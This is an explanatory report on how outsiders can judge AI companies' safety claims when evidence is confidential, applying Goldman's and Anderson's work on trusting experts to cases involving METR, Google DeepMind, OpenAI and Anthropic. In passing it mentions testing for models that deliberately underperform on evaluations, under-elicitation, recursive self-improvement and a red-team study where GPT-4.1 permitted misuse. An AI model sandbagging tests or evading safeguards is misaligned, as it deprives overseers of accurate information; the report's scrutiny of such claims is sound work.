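# Commercial Confidentiality and the Scrutiny of AI Companies' Safety Claims

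## Background: confidential evidence and the problem of whom to trust

Companies that build advanced AI often tell the public that their models are safe, that a certain risk is low or that development is under control, but keep much of the evidence confidential. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

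A reader of that study can see what METR concluded but not most of the reasons. Many statements from AI companies leave the public in the same position. Philosophers have studied, in other settings, how people should decide whom to believe when they cannot examine the evidence themselves. Several of the terms have narrower meanings than in everyday use, so their definitions come first.

### The basic terms

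In this report, a *reassurance* is a company's public statement that its AI is safe, that a risk is low or that development is under control. Anthropic gave one in its Risk Report of August 2026, which rated the catastrophic risks from AI that automates research as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An outsider can therefore accept one claim in a reassurance and doubt another. METR formed its view after reading a private version of the Risk Report and much other non-public data. *Confidential evidence* is material of this kind, which a claim relies on but the public cannot see. An *outside evaluator* is an organisation, such as METR, that tests a company's models or reviews its safety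 evidence but is not part of the company.

Much of what the public does see comes in a *system card*, the report that a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. The company decides how much detail to give. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, quotes the Claude 4 system card's description of the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, data from third parties, contractors' work, data from consenting users and data that Anthropic generated itself. The quoted passage gives no amounts. A company may also be able to edit what outsiders contribute to a system card. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version.

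Companies may also call information a *trade secret*, which American law defines in section 1839(3) of title 18 of the U.S. Code. The definition covers financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information of every form. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a federal appeals court's instruction for juries, explains that the statute used to refer to "the public" but now refers to another person who could obtain economic value from disclosing or using the information. In practice, this usually means a competitor.

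Under this definition, whether information is a trade secret does not depend on its relevance to safety or on the public's interest in knowing it. The record of a failed safety test can qualify if competitors could profit from it and the company guarded it. The definition also protects the owner against other people without obliging the owner to stay silent, so calling something a trade secret explains why a company may withhold it but does not show that it must.

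*Redaction*, the removal of passages from a document before publication, matters more in some documents than in others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that no further redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where the text notes it. That statement is more useful to readers than blacked-out lines, because only someone who has read a passage can judge whether a conclusion depends on it.

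Two kinds of contract restrict what people may say. A *nondisclosure agreement* (NDA) is a promise not to reveal specified information. It would forbid a former employee of an AI company from saying, "The unpublished March report shows that the model failed nine of its forty safety tests." A *nondisparagement agreement* is a promise not to criticise a party, even on the basis of public information. It would forbid the same employee from saying, "The company released this model too early, as its published system card shows."

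The contracts also differ in what they keep from the public. An NDA covers good news from the March report as well as bad. A nondisparagement agreement bars only criticism, so praise from former staff means little until one knows what they signed. OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in 2024, combined a nondisparagement clause with a threat to *vested equity*, meaning a share in the company that an employee has already earned.

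### Why companies withhold evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. Companies mention two other reasons, legal exposure and embarrassment, less often in their public explanations.

A document has commercial value if competitors could use it, for example to copy a company's method for training a model cheaply. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November study were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company might want to slow its rivals to keep its lead, or because it sincerely believes a faster race would be dangerous. The wording alone does not show which motive Anthropic had.

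Companies may withhold evidence for reasons of security and misuse, because attackers could use it. A test report may describe a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or a weakness in the systems that protect the model from theft. Writers on AI risk call such material an *information hazard*, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. Keeping it secret can serve the public even when the public learns less as a result.

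Legal exposure covers two different situations. In the first, a privacy law or customer contract forbids publication, so the company has little choice. In the second, the company fears that a court or regulator will use the document against it, for instance because the document shows that staff knew of a danger before release. Secrecy then protects the company, possibly at the expense of the people the danger affects.

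Companies may also withhold information to avoid embarrassment. Disclosing a poor test result may teach rivals nothing, help no attacker and break no law, yet still drive away customers, investors or recruits. Companies seldom give this reason, and seldom need to, because another ground for confidentiality often covers the same document. Outsiders have little means of detecting this motive. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. But they also consider many details that bear on safety to be legitimately confidential, and say that these need expert interpretation anyway.

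Several grounds for withholding can apply to one document. Take an imaginary internal report on whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. One page contains working attack instructions, another gives the amount of computing power behind the model, an email in the appendix records a safety engineer's warning, and the summary gives a score far worse than the company had hoped. The company could truthfully say that publishing the report would help criminals, but that wouldn't explain why it also withheld the score. When a company gives one good reason for withholding a whole report, readers should ask which pages that reason applies to.

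### Goldman's novice and the experts

Suppose a company says a model is safe and an outside critic says it is not. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the general form of this situation the novice/2-experts problem. The novice either has no opinions on the subject or does not trust them enough to judge between the experts. Goldman asks whether such a person, while remaining a novice, can have good grounds for believing one expert over the other. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a novice may lack all of an expert's reasons for a conclusion but still have other reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. For example, a juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether each eyewitness was present and how well each one sees.

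Confidentiality makes the novice's position worse in a way that Goldman, whose novice lacks training, did not have in mind. A professor of computer science who reads a redacted report still lacks the evidence despite having the training, and further study will not supply it. When a company keeps the evidence confidential, almost everyone outside is a novice to some degree, including the company's critics. Because outsiders cannot examine the company's R, they must rely on whichever kinds of R* remain. Goldman lists five sources of evidence, and secrecy weakens some more than others.

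Goldman begins with the experts' own arguments. A novice who can check the premises, and can see that they support the conclusion, has direct justification for believing it. The novice loses this justification when the premises are confidential. Goldman also describes an indirect route. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal, the novice may take this as a sign that the first has greater expertise. Secrecy undermines this route too, because a critic cannot rebut an internal test without seeing it, while the company can answer almost any criticism by citing data that nobody else has. The company then looks stronger in debate whether or not it is right.

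The second source is agreement from other experts, and here Goldman uses some probability theory. Let H be the claim that a model's risk is low, and let X be the company. When a novice learns that X believes H, the strength of this evidence is the ratio

P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H),

that is, how probable X's belief is if H is true, divided by how probable it is if H is false. When a second expert Y agrees, the novice should multiply by a further ratio:

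P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H).

If Y simply follows X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1 and Y's agreement adds no further evidence about H. Goldman shows that this is also true when Y follows X only some of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to follow X whether H is true or false. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

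Suppose, for illustration, that the company would announce low risk in 95% of the cases where risk is low and in 50% of the cases where it is not. The ratio of these figures is 1.9, so the announcement moves a reader from even odds to a probability of about 66% that risk is low. If ten commentators have read only the announcement and would repeat it equally often in either case, their agreement leaves the probability at 66%. Now add an evaluator who has seen the evidence and would agree with the company 90% of the time if risk is low and 30% of the time if it is not. This second ratio is 3, the product of the two ratios is 5.7, and the probability rises to about 85%. Confidentiality does harm by reducing the number of people whose agreement can add weight to a reassurance, since only those with some way of their own to learn the facts can do so. Goldman allows that Y may learn them partly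 through X, for example by studying X's reasons and looking hard for faults in them.

The third kind of evidence is the judgments of what Goldman calls meta-experts, people who rate the experts, and he includes formal credentials among these. Anyone can still look up where a company's safety researchers trained and what they have published. But secrecy hides the particular work that supports the company's reassurance, so other scientists can rate the researchers but not that work. Full disclosure would not immediately solve a further problem. On Goldman's account, credentials certify that a person has mastered the accepted methods of a field. They certify less in a field with few such methods, and Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

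Evidence of interests and biases, the fourth source, is the least affected by secrecy, because it is public knowledge that an AI company profits when people think its products are safe. Goldman illustrates the effect of such interests with research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of studies with pharmaceutical sponsors. The gap gives a novice a reason to ask who paid for a study, though it does not show which studies were wrong. Secrecy can still hide the details of these interests. Brundage and colleagues note that when AI companies give outsiders access to non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Critics can have interests too. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its findings to attract funding,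 and a group that raises money by warning of catastrophe is open to the same suspicion.

Past track record is the last of the five, and Goldman thinks it may be the novice's best. Laypeople can use it because a statement they cannot assess at one time may be easy to check later. Almost nobody in 2001 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will know. An expert whose predictions repeatedly come true earns trust from people who could not have made them. Confidentiality delays or prevents this checking. If a company predicts that its safeguards will hold, and they fail in an internal trial that nobody reports, outsiders cannot count the failure against the company's record. Track records are also slow to show who is right about rare events. If a company puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1% and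 a critic puts it at 10%, a year without one has a probability of 99% on the company's view and 90% on the critic's, which favours the company's view by a factor of only 1.1.

Goldman concludes that the novice's prospects are mixed. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He accepts that the five sources distinguish good experts from bad ones, but denies that novices can use them well in a lasting dispute, because each one calls for expertise that the novice lacks. Agreement, for example, is hard to judge because scientists rightly depend on each other's work, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell healthy dependence from herd behaviour. Each side accuses the other of bias. Levy suspects that where track records are clear enough for a novice to read, the dispute will already have ended. On his view, people use Goldman's sources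 mainly to extend trust from those they already trust to others, which helps only if the people they first trusted deserved it.

This objection seems strong for technical questions, such as whether a test really measures a dangerous ability, but weaker for questions about conduct. If someone discloses the documents, a careful reader without scientific training can establish whether a company published a test, whether it held a veto over a review and what a former employee signed. It is harder to judge what those facts imply, and Levy's doubts apply there too.

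### Anderson's tests of honesty and responsibility

Democratic policy often rests on science that most citizens cannot assess. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that this need not undermine democracy, because citizens can judge whom to trust by considering expertise, honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility. Her test case is climate change, where she thinks a person with a high school education and a search engine can find enough information to make that judgment.

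Expertise includes access to the evidence as well as the skill to evaluate it, and a company's own researchers often have more of this expertise than anyone else. For Anderson, honesty requires saying what one believes and not misleading people by reporting only some of one's beliefs. Reasons to doubt a person's honesty include conflicts of interest, earlier scientific dishonesty, selective use of data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. A company could fail this standard without publishing anything false if it released the favourable tests and withheld the others. Detecting that failure requires knowing what the company withheld.

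Epistemic responsibility means answering to other inquirers. Someone who wants the public to accept a claim on their word alone, while refusing to account for it, is in Anderson's terms arrogant and therefore not trustworthy. She lists several warning signs:

- refusing to share data "for no good reason", or to describe methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work;
- taking claims to the press or to politicians before putting them to experts;
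- repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation.

A reassurance based on confidential evidence shows the first sign almost by definition, and often the second. Her criteria therefore conflict, because the people best placed to know are also the least open to checking.

Because of the words "for no good reason", Anderson's criterion does not count against a company that withholds instructions for an attack. But a layperson who cannot see the material can hardly tell whether it contains such instructions. Levy raises a similar objection to Anderson's test of responsiveness. The test identifies people who ignore their critics, but well-prepared speakers give smooth replies that a novice finds convincing, whether or not they are sound. A company with a capable communications staff can answer every criticism without disclosing any more evidence.

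Brundage and colleagues think that confidential review can largely take the place of open checking, and compare AI companies with businesses that open their accounts to financial auditors under strict terms. Cotra sees value in outside reviewers but doubts that auditing can come first. Financial auditors apply agreed standards, and Cotra argues that the study of how humans might lose control of AI is too young to have them. Standards would have to come from evidence that many researchers can examine and debate. The disagreement matters most for claims about loss of control, since auditors have more established practice to draw on for better-understood matters, such as whether a company stores its models securely. Anderson advises suspending judgment on questions where trustworthy experts have not yet reached a consensus, and this advice would currently apply to many reassurances about the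 most serious risks.

### Questions to put to a reassurance

Neither philosopher offers a procedure that turns confidential evidence into public knowledge. Their work does suggest what to look for when the evidence is out of reach, and in what order:

1. What exactly does the company claim, what does the claim rest on, and how much of that can the public see?
2. What reason does the company give for withholding the rest, and does the reason fit the particular material?
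3. How far should the withholding itself lower confidence in the claim?
4. When evidence behind the company's earlier claims came out, did it support them?
5. Who outside the company has seen the evidence, and what do the terms of access allow them to say?
6. Have current or former employees signed away the freedom to criticise, and what might they lose by speaking?
7. Given those limits, what can one infer from what employees say, or from their silence?
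8. Do the company's critics pass the same tests?

The last question concerns *AI risk organisations*, non-profit research or advocacy groups concerned mainly with catastrophe from advanced AI. Some of them, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also keep work secret, and believing their warnings can require the same kind of trust as believing a company's reassurance.

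## Finding out what a company's reassurance rests on

Anyone can begin to assess a reassurance without special access. The first step is to write down exactly what the company asserts, including the date, the model and any qualifying words. The second is to name the evidence the company would need to know that the assertion is true. Comparing that evidence with what the company has published shows how far an outsider can check the claim.

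A strong safety claim and a weak one can sound alike, so the exact wording matters. "Our model cannot help anyone build a weapon" covers everyone who might ever use the model. "Our tests found no sign that the model helps novices build a weapon" covers only some tests, one version of the model and one kind of user. The date also matters. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies change their models and the software around them.

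### Degrees of checkability

Imagine a company that says its chatbot refuses to help with crimes. It could support the claim in any of these ways, from the least checkable to the most:

1. **Bare assertion.** The company says that the chatbot reliably refuses.
2. **A number without a method.** The company says that the chatbot refuses 98% of criminal requests, but not which requests it tried or what counted as a refusal.
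3. **A number with a method.** The company also explains how it chose 1,000 requests, how it graded the replies and which version it tested. Outsiders can now criticise the design, but they still take the result on trust.
4. **Data released.** The company publishes the replies and the grades. Outsiders can recount them, regrade them and look for patterns the company missed. They still have to trust that the company left nothing out.
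5. **A test that others can repeat.** Outsiders can put the same requests to the same version of the chatbot and see what happens.

The scale measures what the public can check, not how likely the claim is to be true. A bare assertion may be correct, and a company may have good reason not to publish a thousand criminal requests. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit gives. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels and could rule out significant deception at the highest, though the top two levels are not yet feasible. A good audit can therefore give people grounds to believe a claim they cannot check themselves.

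A published method does not guarantee a sound conclusion either. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives the example of PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022. Readers who trusted the announcement would have overrated the model. People now generally consider PaLM worse for most purposes than a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, partly because it did badly with the common technique of prompting a model to reason step by step. The article adds that such exaggeration can be unintentional, since measuring performance is hard.

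Most reassurances combine several claims, which can fall at different degrees, so it helps to grade each one separately. It also helps to grade the step from the evidence to the conclusion, because a company may describe a test in detail and then merely assert that the result means the model is safe.

### Google DeepMind's claim about its own progress

One of the main worries about advanced AI is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build its own successors and so speeds up progress, perhaps too much for people to keep it safe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report published in October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that AI is automating some components of the research while humans remain involved.

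"End-to-end" is an important qualification. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 20 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding five times faster. The coding now takes four days and the project takes 84, so the whole process is only about 19% faster. A company could therefore see a dramatic change in how its programmers work and truthfully report a small change overall. A reader also needs to know whether a 19% gain would count as "significant".

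To justify the finding, Google would need a measure of how fast its AI was improving and an estimate of how fast it would have improved without AI's help. For the first, it used an internal capability index, which had risen at a steady rate according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment. Google also said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code.

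A steady rise in the index is weaker evidence against an AI speedup than it looks. Suppose the index has been rising by ten points a year, but research is getting harder and without AI the rise would have slowed to eight. If AI's help brings it back to ten, the graph stays straight even though AI has raised the pace by 25%. Google's explanation of Argon's high score is hard to check for the same reason. An outsider would need to know how much extra computing power went into the model and how many points that amount usually adds.

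The index is also Google's own. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale that anyone can consult, so outsiders can compare companies on it and dispute the choice of tests. They can do the same with an internal index only if the company publishes the tests and scores behind it. Without these, outsiders have at best the trend figure and a description of how Google produced it. The conclusion that AI had not caused a significant speed-up is harder to check than the trend, because it also depends on what would have happened without AI.

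Google has described the same activity differently elsewhere. In September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that the company had begun presenting its pace of releases as a sign that it was at the forefront of recursive self-improvement. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

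These statements don't strictly contradict the October finding. Things may have changed since then, and AI could contribute a lot to some improvements without shortening the whole process much. The term is also loose. Fortune describes a model that improves its own code, while The News International includes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones, which could cover ordinary programming help. Still, Google played down the effect in a safety report and emphasized it when discussing its competitive position. An estimate of how much longer Argon would have taken without AI would let readers compare the two accounts.

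For comparison, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November study of Anthropic as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This does not refute Google, since the two companies may differ. Outsiders can see the doubling for themselves on Epoch AI's public index, but Anthropic's redactions make it much harder to check how much of the acceleration AI caused.

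### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had been able to mitigate serious mental health problems with ChatGPT and would relax some of its restrictions, including those on erotica for verified adults. This was a bare assertion. Two weeks later OpenAI published numbers, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated how many users showed signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week, and how much better its updated GPT-5 model handled their conversations:

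| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Estimated fall in unsatisfactory replies in actual use | Test score of the earlier GPT-5 | Test score of the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 80% | 50% | 97% |

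The small percentages in the second column represent large numbers of people. Altman had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000.

OpenAI disclosed part of its method. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work, and the company had written guides to what a good reply should contain. When clinicians graded the same replies, they agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. This agreement rate is useful for interpreting the high test scores, because a model can score 91% on an automated test while qualified people still disagree about roughly a quarter of such replies. OpenAI also warned that these conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in measurement could considerably alter the estimates.

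Outsiders could not examine the conversations, and users' privacy is a good reason for that. They also could not run the tests, which used deliberately difficult cases, or see how the automated grader applied the guides. Privacy is a weaker explanation for other omissions, such as the starting rate behind the 65% fall in unsatisfactory replies that OpenAI reported. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 60% to 21% are both falls of 65%, but the second would leave about one reply in five unsatisfactory.

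Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI and is a listed contributor to Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing*, pointed out another omission in a New York Times essay, *I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About 'Erotica'* (2025). OpenAI had not said how common these signs were in earlier months, so readers could not tell whether the problem was shrinking. Adler argued that people deserved more than the company's word and asked it to prove its claim. He suggested that it publish the figures regularly, perhaps quarterly, as some other technology companies do with comparable data. This was a modest request, since totals would not reveal anyone's conversations.

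Even a full series of figures would not show whether ChatGPT causes distress, because among 800 million people, many will have symptoms of psychosis or thoughts of suicide whatever software they use. Researchers would need to compare users with similar people who use ChatGPT less or not at all. OpenAI's figures concern a narrower claim, that the newer model responds better than the older one. For that claim, OpenAI has given numbers and part of its method, which is a real improvement on Altman's announcement.

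### Models released without a system card

For some models, the public had even less information at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the report that other companies call a system card. The company explained that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish documentation later. It published a six-page card on 16 April and a longer technical report in June, when it made the model generally available.

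In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

The label "experimental" tells customers that a product may be unreliable. It does little to show that people cannot misuse the product, since that depends on who can get access and what the model can do, and the public could already use this model. For the three weeks before the card appeared, Google's claim to have tested the model had no published evidence to support it. The card was reassuring. It reported a significant increase in some capabilities but said that the model had not reached any of Google's Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which the company thinks a model could pose a severe risk.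 Readers who doubted the model's safety in March could not have known this.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. In May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, added that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than the company's o3 model.

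This is a better argument than Google's. Published tests of a stronger model give some indication of the most a weaker one could do, but much less of how the weaker one behaves, such as whether it goes along with a harmful request. Outsiders could test GPT-4.1's behaviour directly because OpenAI sold access to the model. TechCrunch reported in April that the security firm SplxAI had run about 1,000 simulated cases, in which GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and permitted deliberate misuse more often than the older GPT-4o. Access to a model can sometimes make up for a missing document, at least for behaviour that ordinary users can bring about.

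Google's reporting has since become much fuller. The Gemini 4 Argon report runs to at least 90 pages and includes sections on outside testing and on whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. The date a company publishes such a report is still worth recording. Google DeepMind's list of these reports, *Model cards*, has a single column for the date each one was published or updated. The entry for Gemini 4 Argon gives an update on 13 October 2026, so a later reader cannot tell from it whether the first version came out with the model or after it.

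### Whether company reports support their conclusions

A report can be published on time and still not contain evidence that justifies the company's claim. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that scrutinises AI companies, examined the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe tests for dangerous abilities. He argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that the evidence usually falls short. His main complaint is that the models often appear to do well on the tests, especially in biology and cyberattacks, and the companies seldom explain why such results indicate safety.

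Stein-Perlman gives an example in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which implies that they could not do so yet. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI considered the test nearly too easy to be informative, and it matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the others. OpenAI gave the scores and the method behind them, but did not explain how they supported its conclusion or what scores would have changed it.

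A second complaint concerns *elicitation*, testers' efforts to draw out a model's best performance, for example with better prompts, useful tools or repeated attempts. Failure on a test shows that a model lacks an ability only if the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed. Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks of two to eight hours. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic had substantially under-elicited the model on at least one test, and probably on more. He adds that the companies publish too little for outsiders to judge how serious the problem is.

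A company could answer that disclosing the threshold between safe and dangerous scores might help someone who wants to cross it. This seems a fair defence of keeping test questions secret, but a weaker one for keeping the threshold secret, since a threshold contains no instructions. Two of the companies soon changed their claims about biology. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, as a precaution. Their reassurances then depended less on what the models were unable to do and more on the strength of the safeguards, which requires different evidence.

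*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found similar gaps when it compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a published standard for describing chemical and biological tests. Each report included some useful details that the others lacked, so no company could claim that everything it left out was impossible to publish. All three were weak on examples of test material and on elicitation conditions, which supports Stein-Perlman's second complaint. However, the study scored only the documentation, so a poorly described test may still have been a good one.

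*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access to the model. Readers need these details to apply Goldman's advice about experts' interests. They also need them to interpret a reassuring result, since an evaluator who could only chat with the finished product had fewer ways to find a problem than one who could examine the model's internal workings.

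The broadest of these surveys is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. They score each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, with one point for each yes. The questions cover how the developer built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 companies. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31.

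Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition introduced new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, all of them below average. But leaving those three out raises the average only to about 46. Some companies' scores also dropped sharply. Meta's went from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

A high score means a company discloses a lot, and a company could earn one by openly describing an unsafe product. IBM's result shows that a large business can answer nearly all the questions, although IBM has less to lose than companies competing to build the most capable models. The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how their models were used and what effects they had after release. An outsider would need information about computing power to check Google's explanation of Argon's high score, and information about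 use to check whether OpenAI's updated model had helped people in distress.

### What outsiders have done with released data

In late 2026 OpenAI began publishing more data about its own research, and outsiders drew their own conclusions from it. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

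In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used these data, along with figures from Google's Argon report, to test some influential forecasts. He measures tasks by how long a person would need and compares estimates of the length that AI can complete 80% of the time. An extrapolation from public benchmarks put that length at 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. This is 133 times Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies about 12 and 9 minutes respectively. He concludes that AI is far less capable in real research than the forecasts assume.

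Critics could dispute this conclusion because they had the same data. Naam lists three of their objections: the public index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks as set, an AI that did everything else perfectly would score only 85%, and a few ordinary mistakes would take it below 80%. Naam could do little to settle the objection about Anthropic because the company had not published comparable data, and he criticises it for that.

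On 22 November OpenAI went further and published the record of its models' *pretraining loss*, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, called a token, from the pieces before it. The loss measures how badly it does this on text that it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token when predicting it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity*, another way of expressing the same quantity, is e raised to the power L. It equals 2 when the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code.

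Researchers have known for years that loss falls in a fairly regular way as companies use more computing power. A common form of this *scaling law* is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computing power, E is the part of the loss that no amount of it can remove, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from data. If a company multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year, the removable part of the loss shrinks by the same proportion each time. A removable loss of 1.00 that shrinks by 20% a year falls by 0.20 in the first year, 0.16 in the second and 0.128 in the third. The law therefore predicts that improvement will slow down unless computing power grows faster or something else changes.

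With the published record, METR could compare this prediction with what had happened. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), it calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The calculation required several years of results on the same measure, which Adler had also wanted for the mental health figures. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made it from a statement that pretraining was going well, or from a single score for the newest model.

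The finding is hardly reassuring, and OpenAI did not present its data as reassurance. The company wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI may also gain from releasing such data, because rapid progress impresses investors and recruits. But anyone could use the published figures to argue that the trend was dangerous, or that OpenAI had misread it.

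Outsiders can analyse the released data, but they cannot repeat the test and measure the loss themselves because they do not have OpenAI's code or its unreleased models. That makes it hard for them to exclude some less dramatic explanations. For example, newer models might have trained on code very similar to the test material. If the test material includes recent code, AI may have written much of it, and such code may be easier for a model to predict than code that people wrote. Outsiders can redo METR's calculation, but they have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that its models had not already seen the text.

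## Testing the reasons given for withholding evidence

Each reason for secrecy needs to be checked against the particular item being withheld. If OpenAI had published the code it used as test data to measure its models' loss, rivals could have read it, and future models might have trained on it, which would have spoiled the test. Those are good reasons to keep the code private, but they would not have justified withholding the loss figures, which OpenAI published.

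### The case for confidentiality

Much of what an AI company knows costs a lot to discover but little to copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. Training produces the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns, and a thief who copies them has the model. Ideas are even easier to take. The paper cites an estimate that progress in algorithms halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company with two years of private improvements would need only an eighth of the computing power of a rival still using the old methods. If the company published the improvements, the rival could close the gap at almost no cost. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" when it left GPT-4's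 internal structure out of the model's technical report, although it had described GPT-3's.

The argument applies more clearly to training than to computing power, Anthropic's two examples of commercially sensitive material. A rival could adopt training methods directly. Figures for computing power contain no method, but a rival could use them to see how much computing a result took and decide whether to attempt it. AI companies also feared that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to competitors, according to two people familiar with the discussions, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

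The argument that disclosure helps attackers is strongest for details of safeguards. If a company trains a filter to block requests for help with weapons, someone who knows its training examples can guess what it will miss. Bucknall and colleagues point out that such details can also be commercially valuable, because a company with better safeguards can release products that its rivals cannot. A company may therefore have two good reasons to withhold them.

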